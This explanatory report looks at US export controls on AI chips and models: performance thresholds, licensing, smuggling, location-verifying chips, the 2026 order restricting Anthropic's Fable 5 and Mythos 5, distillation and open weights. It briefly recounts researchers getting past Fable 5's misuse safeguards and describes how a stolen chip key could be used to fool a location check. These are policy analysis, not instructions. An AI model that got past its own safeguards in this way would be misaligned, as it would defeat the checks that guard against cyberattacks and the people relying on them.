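| Makers | A few American companies, later also Japanese ones | Every major workstation company |
| Price | Tens of millions of dollars | A few hundred thousand dollars or less for a basic version |
| Installation | Often special cooling and power, with the maker's engineers present | An ordinary room |
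| Sales | Directly from the maker | Often through dealers |
| Upgrades | Usually by the maker | By the customer |

The maker's service engineers were especially important because they visited the computer regularly and could see if someone had moved or expanded it. Some machines could still be controlled in 1995. At least 250 installations around the world were faster than any computer that could not be controlled, and the largest machines cost more than $10 million each and sold in the tens at most. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

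## How do controls on AI chips work, and are they controls on use?

The Cold War controls on supercomputers worked partly because only a few companies made the machines. Advanced AI chips also depend on only a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. Both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their best chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which feeds them data quickly and comes almost entirely from three companies.

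Officials can count chips, which they could never do with copies of an encryption program. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A single chip is much easier to hide because it fits in a suitcase.

Many of these chips never enter the United States, but American law reaches them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers foreign-made goods if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS extended this rule in 2020 to chips that any company made for Huawei, and that the U.S. government later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their own controls on chipmaking machines. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April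 2026 proposal by members of Congress to tighten controls on these machines further.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS identifies the most important chips by their *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = TOPS × bit length

The bit length matters because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 either way. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

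| Chip | Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (TOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | About 15,800 |
| H20 (2023, for China) | 148 | 2,368 |

BIS originally set the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) at 4,800, just below the A100's score. Like the 1990s limits on computer speed, TPP is based on the hardware's specifications. But it leaves out how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory or with other chips, and both affect how useful the chip is for AI.

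### Rules and redesigned chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the chip limits in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, a figure that ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists. The speed of exchange mattered because training a large model requires many chips to share results constantly.

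Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but could exchange only 400 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language models.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a second measure, *performance density*, to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if the density is 5.92 or more. If a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four equal chips,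 each has a TPP of only 1,600 but a density of 8, so the strictest controls still apply.

A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both groups. Its TPP was 2,368, below the 2,400 minimum for the first group. With an area of about 814 square millimetres, its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 minimum for the second.

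The new limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card for home computers with a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China. As with workstations in the 1990s, a consumer product had reached a limit meant for specialised machines, this time in about a year.

Even with these redesigns, the controls reduced the performance of the chips Chinese buyers could get. The first rule left them with somewhat slower connections, and the second with about 85% less calculating speed than the H100. The H20 partly made up for this with fast memory, which is especially useful for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia then planned another chip with a slower type of memory.

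Frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to allow more time before such rules take effect, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

### Licences for sale

The US government began to loosen its restrictions on sales to China in August 2025, when it agreed to license the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there, in return for 25%. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

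In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but it now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. These limits are just high enough to admit AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900. The main conditions are:

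- The seller may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

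Only the last condition concerns who will use the chips. The first two protect the supply of chips to American customers, which has little to do with preventing misuse.

The laboratory test also helped the government collect its 25%. The chips come from Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that this may be unlawful because the export control statute forbids fees in connection with licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration's supporters can answer that the tariff is on imports and could apply to some chips that stay in the country. A court may never decide the question, because Nvidia has little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets it sell more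 chips.

The licences led to few sales at first, and deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The Chinese government also required import licences, and in August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two large internet companies. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had an American allowance of up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. That requirement was hard to reconcile with American policy, which was still to refuse deliveries to Chinese companies' sites abroad by default.

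Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American officials do not seem to have been holding the chips back. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

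### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing who could not lawfully import them.

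BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it cited reports of Chinese companies using restricted chips in foreign data centres. It asked cloud companies for advice on further rules. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners would have been exempt. The rule would have capped the total computing power that most other countries could import, with easier terms for approved data centres. BIS would almost certainly have refused exports to China and Russia.

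American companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access, and it also removed the rule's controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept some of the rule's provisions, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

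The November regulation is narrower than the Diffusion Rule in most countries, but its data-centre provision deals with renting more directly. BIS decides case by case whether to license chips for data centres that supply more than 12 million units of TPP to companies based in China or another listed country. Data centres that were already supplying that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

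The limit of 12 million units of TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 hours to train its V3 model in 2024, and 760 such chips could have done that in about five months. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2024 bill, would take them more than ten years at 40% of their peak speed. The limit therefore allows a good deal of research but not the training of the largest models.

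A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. That would rarely work for training a large model, since BIS counts linked data centres together. The work of running a finished model is easier to divide, because separate sites can handle different users' requests without communicating. A company could probably serve many customers without any one supplier crossing the limit.

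The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the regulation's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals could be challenged.

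### A control on users more than uses

The chip controls depend on several different facts:

| Provision | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits, from 2022 | The chip's performance, and the destination or the buyer's home country | The seller needs a licence |
| Licences for five countries, 2026 | The same performance limits, and the destination | The seller needs a licence, unless the buyer is American |
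| Data-centre control, 2026 | The chip's performance, the customers' home countries and the amount of computing power | The seller needs a licence, and so may the data centre |

The data-centre provision is legally an end-use control, but it depends more on who the customer is than on what they do with the chips. A data centre needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company studying proteins, but not to a British company doing the same study. The customer's use matters only in the exemption for commercial recommender systems.

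BIS says the exemption covers systems that do not pose the same threat to national security, but the exemption could be hard to enforce. Recommender systems can run on the same chips as chatbots, and a data centre that rents out whole machines may not see what its customers are running. BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, which is usually easier to find out than what those customers run.

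Duties on sellers and data centres are easier to enforce than duties on users abroad. A law that prohibited anyone from designing weapons with AI would be a true use rule, but an American court could do little to a Chinese military laboratory that broke it. BIS can enforce its rules against Nvidia, and it can stop a foreign data centre from getting more chips. Ordinary Chinese businesses lose access as well, which BIS accepts because it believes the same computing power could support weapons development and cyberattacks.

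### Smuggling

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the chip controls, and nobody knows how much of it there is. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 935,000 H20s. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the smuggling as large enough to undermine the controls.

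Prosecutors have proved some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A larger case is unproven. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

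Chinese companies can also get chips by hiding who is ordering them. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, which had apparently believed it was working for another Chinese company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such parts, which would make this case far larger than any known smuggling case.

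The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave more duties to manufacturers and chip packaging companies, which must now presume that an advanced processor falls under the strictest controls unless they have good evidence that it does not. A November 2026 regulation reduced the kinds of evidence they can use when the chip's designer comes from certain countries.

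### Delay and substitution

Some evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. That December DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

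Statements like these are useful evidence because DeepSeek gains little by admitting weakness. But they come from one company, and other things besides a chip shortage can delay a model. Chinese models have also become popular despite the controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports export controls, says their share of worldwide AI use rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. That growth does not show that Chinese companies have enough chips of their own, because anyone can run many of these models on American chips outside China.

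Critics argue that the controls encourage China to replace American chips. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to accept a slower Huawei chip and rewrite its software. If it can't buy from Nvidia, it buys from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its products. On this view, the United States gives up sales and influence to delay China, and ends up with a stronger competitor. TrendForce, a market research company, expected Chinese suppliers to increase their share of the country's AI chip market to 50% in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

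The domestic share of chips can rise without any increase in domestic production. If China buys 70 foreign chips and 30 domestic ones, and the controls cut the foreign ones to 30, the domestic share rises from 30% to 50%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before and the country has 40 fewer. Judging the critics' argument requires knowing how many chips Chinese factories make, how good they are, and how many they would have made without the controls.

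Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. In 2014, eight years before the first chip limits, its government adopted a plan to build a leading chip industry by 2030. Beijing's 2026 restrictions on importing the H200, an American chip that Washington was willing to license, are further evidence. Critics can answer that Beijing had learned from earlier American bans not to depend on Nvidia. Both explanations are plausible, but the import restrictions make it doubtful that selling China more American chips now would keep it dependent on them.

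Supporters also argue that demand alone cannot produce advanced chips. FDD Action lists three things that hold China back: high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins memory and processors, and the manufacture of processors. Controls on chipmaking machines are central to this argument because they limit how many substitutes Chinese factories can make to meet the demand that chip controls create.

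Those limits have gaps. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, which was leading China's work on high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American equipment because BIS had not put it on the Entity List. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter restrictions as China appeared to be making breakthroughs in chipmaking, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). The controls have probably delayed China somewhat, but the delay matters less if China uses American machines to catch up.

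### Chips that report their location

BIS can see from export records where a seller said its chips were going, but not where they are now. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with this. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that leave the country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted a chip.

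The best-known method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 400 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point. A slow response could come from a distant chip or a congested network, so the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't find a missing one.

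If Commerce chose this method, the act would impose a design mandate like CALEA's, requiring a capability but leaving the engineering to manufacturers. But the committee's version also allows inspections and other physical measures, which would not change the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. A smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

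In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced optional software that could help data centres track the location of their chips.

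The security objections resemble those to key escrow. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip in August 2025 when he argued against building backdoors and remote "kill switches" into chips. A flaw in a tracking feature on one popular chip could affect data centres worldwide. A government that can require location reports might later ask for the power to switch chips off.

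The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Someone who stole Clipper's keys could listen to private calls, but a chip's location key would only let a thief impersonate that chip. A location check does not need access to the customer's data or control of the chip. Its safety in practice would depend on the design, so Congress could reduce the risk by requiring manufacturers to publish their designs for outside testing and by prohibiting remote shutdown.

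Stolen location keys would still be a problem for enforcement. A smuggler could copy the key out of a chip, leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the server's messages, and send the chip to China. Extracting a key from well-protected hardware is difficult, and doing it for thousands of chips would be expensive. Disconnecting the chips from the internet would be easier, but the chips would then stop answering the server, and investigators would know which ones to look for first.

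Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to an American company or agency. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 in July 2025, although no reporting requirement existed. Buyers in friendly countries might object less because they already tell the seller where to deliver the chips, but they would be accepting continuing checks instead of declaring the location once.

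On 8 December 2026 congressional negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Location checks would help BIS enforce its rules on where chips may go, but they would not show who was using the chips. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass every check even if a company in Beijing were renting it, so BIS would still have to rely on the data centre to identify its customers.

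## Can export law control model weights and access to models?

A government that wants to keep AI from foreign rivals can try to control the finished model as well as the chips. Export law developed around things that cross borders, such as processors and blueprints, but a developer can sell access to a model worldwide without sending anyone a copy.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things a rule might control: a model's weights, use of a model that stays on its developer's servers, and the particular answers a model gives.

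| What the rule controls | What a foreign user would otherwise get | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The whole model, to run or alter without the developer | The developer, until it hands over or publishes a copy |
| Use of a hosted model | Answers over the internet | The developer, for as long as it runs the model |
| Individual answers | Particular information, such as the design of a missile part | The developer, if its software can recognise that information |

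### Copies of the weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. BIS classified them as computer technology, under the code ECCN 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total that would take 20,000 H100 chips about five months at 40% of their peak speed. A developer would have needed a licence to send a copy of the weights to almost any country, with exceptions for companies based in close partner countries.

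BIS left open-weight models out of its controls because a licence cannot keep a file from foreigners who can already download it. For the same reason, it left out any closed model less capable than the best open one. These exemptions resemble the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers in the 1990s, since both exempt technology that governments can no longer control.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but the Trump administration gave up enforcing it two days earlier and BIS later deleted the entry, so nobody knows how well the rule would have worked.

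It would probably have changed little for the leading American companies, which already kept their weights secret for commercial reasons. Its main effect would have been to limit where they could store copies abroad. Theft would have remained the larger danger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

The entry also did not cover people who used a model over the internet. When the government wanted to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it had to find another legal basis.

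### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

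Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central requirement, quoted in News Times (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" wherever located. That term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and it included some of Anthropic's staff. US law calls the release of controlled technology or source code to such a person a *deemed export*.

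Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government gave its reasons mostly through the press. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that officials had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the model.

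Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer could make its safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

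Anthropic had sales to protect, but its comparison is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict if it is wrong, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Even if the comparison is right, officials had a reasonable concern that a broader bypass could have given the public something close to Mythos 5, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5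 again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly blocks more requests from programmers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for government research.

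Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. But officials obtained a new safeguard and several commitments in less than three weeks, so the export order may have worked as a bargaining tool. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. The Clinton administration used export permissions in much the same way to promote key recovery.

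In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees policymakers moving from controlling things such as weights and hardware towards controlling use, meaning who may use a model, how and for what. The June order only partly fits that description. Its licence requirement depended on the model and the user's nationality, so a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract needed a licence as much as a Russian spy planning an attack. It was therefore a technology rule, even though it could apply without any copy of the technology moving. The new classifier comes closer to regulating use because it screens individual requests, but Anthropic runs it and no statute requires it.

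### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

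BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the agency has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner was new.

Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also shut out British and Japanese users. Lutnick could have argued in his letter that a Russian agent can easily pose as a British customer, but he did not, and he named no military-intelligence use that the models would assist.

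The difficulty with the 2018 act is procedural. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the consultation and public notice that the act requires before it treats something as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review. This may be right about the letters, but it does not explain why the act's own procedure would not apply.

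Even with the right procedure, Commerce would have had to show that using a hosted model involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. The user types a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company can therefore give a foreign colleague in the United States a working program in object code without making a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat answering that colleague's questions as one.

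The agency's own advice that remote computing was generally not an export supported the same conclusion. Mayer Brown found three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the agency's website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change its position, but courts usually expect it to give reasons, particularly when an industry has relied on the old one for years.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, much as the appeals court in the broadcast flag case inferred the limits of the FCC's authority from earlier statutes. The inference is weaker here, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes pass bills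 merely to remove doubt. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to restrict, since weights are no longer on its list.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. The company had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It said the order was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. It also invoked a limit in the statute on emergency economic powers that protects trade in "informational materials" such as books and films.

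Legion might have lost even if its reading of the regulations was correct, because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As with Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, the government changed course before a court could settle the main question, so the next developer to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

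### Answers that contain controlled information

The case for applying export law is stronger for some individual model outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the regulations define controlled information by its content. A design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model produced it.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would give out information controlled by export law. Its researchers asked plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get around any safeguards, and an expert in arms export rules helped them judge the answers. Every model gave information in at least one category that was probably controlled. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the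 test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much the answers would help a foreign army.

The company that runs the model would probably count as the exporter, because it decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would cover many answers but not all, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something new, and a reply to one person is not a publication.

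Complying with these rules would be very hard. The same chatbot reply might need no licence if it went to a Canadian in Canada, but could be a deemed export if it went to a South African in the United States, and illegal if it went to a Russian in Russia. An expert can take hours to classify one piece of technical information, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds and cannot be sure who is asking. The Just Security article therefore recommends strict duties for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already supply.

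Rozenshtein considers whether the June order could rest on this theory. The theory is hard to apply to the order because Lutnick restricted two whole models and did not identify any controlled information that their answers might contain. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on all foreign use would be a very broad way to stop a small share of the answers.

### Learning from another model's answers

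Even harmless answers can be valuable if someone collects enough of them. *Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. In its simplest form:

1. The developer of the new model, the "student", writes a large number of questions or tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the replies.
3. It trains the student to produce similar replies to the same questions.

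A student model trained by distillation does not get the teacher's weights, and it must already have some ability. It also learns less from a hosted model than from one whose inner workings the student's developer can see. When Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015, their student learned from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible answer, whereas a paying customer usually sees only the finished text.

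In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per exchange, that would be about 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, but a model can learn programming or reasoning much more efficiently from a better model's worked examples than from ordinary web pages.

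Distillation is probably the best argument for treating access as a kind of export, because it gives the foreign company some of the model's ability. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reverse-engineer it.

A licence requirement would mainly stop honest customers unless developers began to check identities thoroughly, because companies that already use false accounts would also lie about their nationality. Developers can also look for accounts that send thousands of similar questions, which would catch American front companies as well as foreign ones.

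### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it held the only copies that mattered. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power when it publishes the weights. Other people can store them, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If someone later discovers a dangerous capability, nobody can recall the copies. Because the export regulations generally exclude published material, a licensing rule would have to apply before publication.

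The US government has considered restricting open model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected public comments in early 2024 and published its report that July. It asked what risk open weights added beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as internet search. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time but recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

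Open models were further behind in late 2024, when the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best ones trailed the best closed models by about a year. A year later, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind.

A control on American closed models can therefore delay most foreign users by only a few months, unless open models are slow to acquire the dangerous ability. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched the result in Amazon's report, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. The US government has no practical way to make a Chinese company apply for a licence before it publishes a model in China.

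A few months can still be useful, because defenders who get a model like Mythos 5 first can find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have an equally good tool. The administration official gave roughly this reason for locking the model down. It is a better argument for releasing a model in stages than for banning all foreigners from using it, because many of the people who maintain important software are foreign.

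Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". The strongest is the moment before publication, when the developer alone can decide whether to release the weights. After that, the best chokepoint is probably hardware. Serving a large model to many users takes many advanced chips, so controls on chips and data centres limit what a foreign company can do with weights it has downloaded. Cloud companies and the websites that distribute models could also refuse to host a particular model. This would inconvenience ordinary users, but a determined group could still share the file privately, and a small model can run on a laptop.

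Restricting publication would also have a drawback. A *Just Security* article against blanket bans on software exports warns that developers would have to find out who their users were, which would destroy the openness that makes open models useful. University researchers, for example, can examine and modify an open model without asking its developer. The article adds that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States.

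### Are model weights speech?

The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code as a way of exchanging ideas but did not settle the status of object code. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. The two cases therefore leave open whether the government could require a licence before weights are published.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) relies on the difference that people write source code partly for one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on dangerous weights would target what they do rather than any message. Courts have accepted limits of that kind even for source code.

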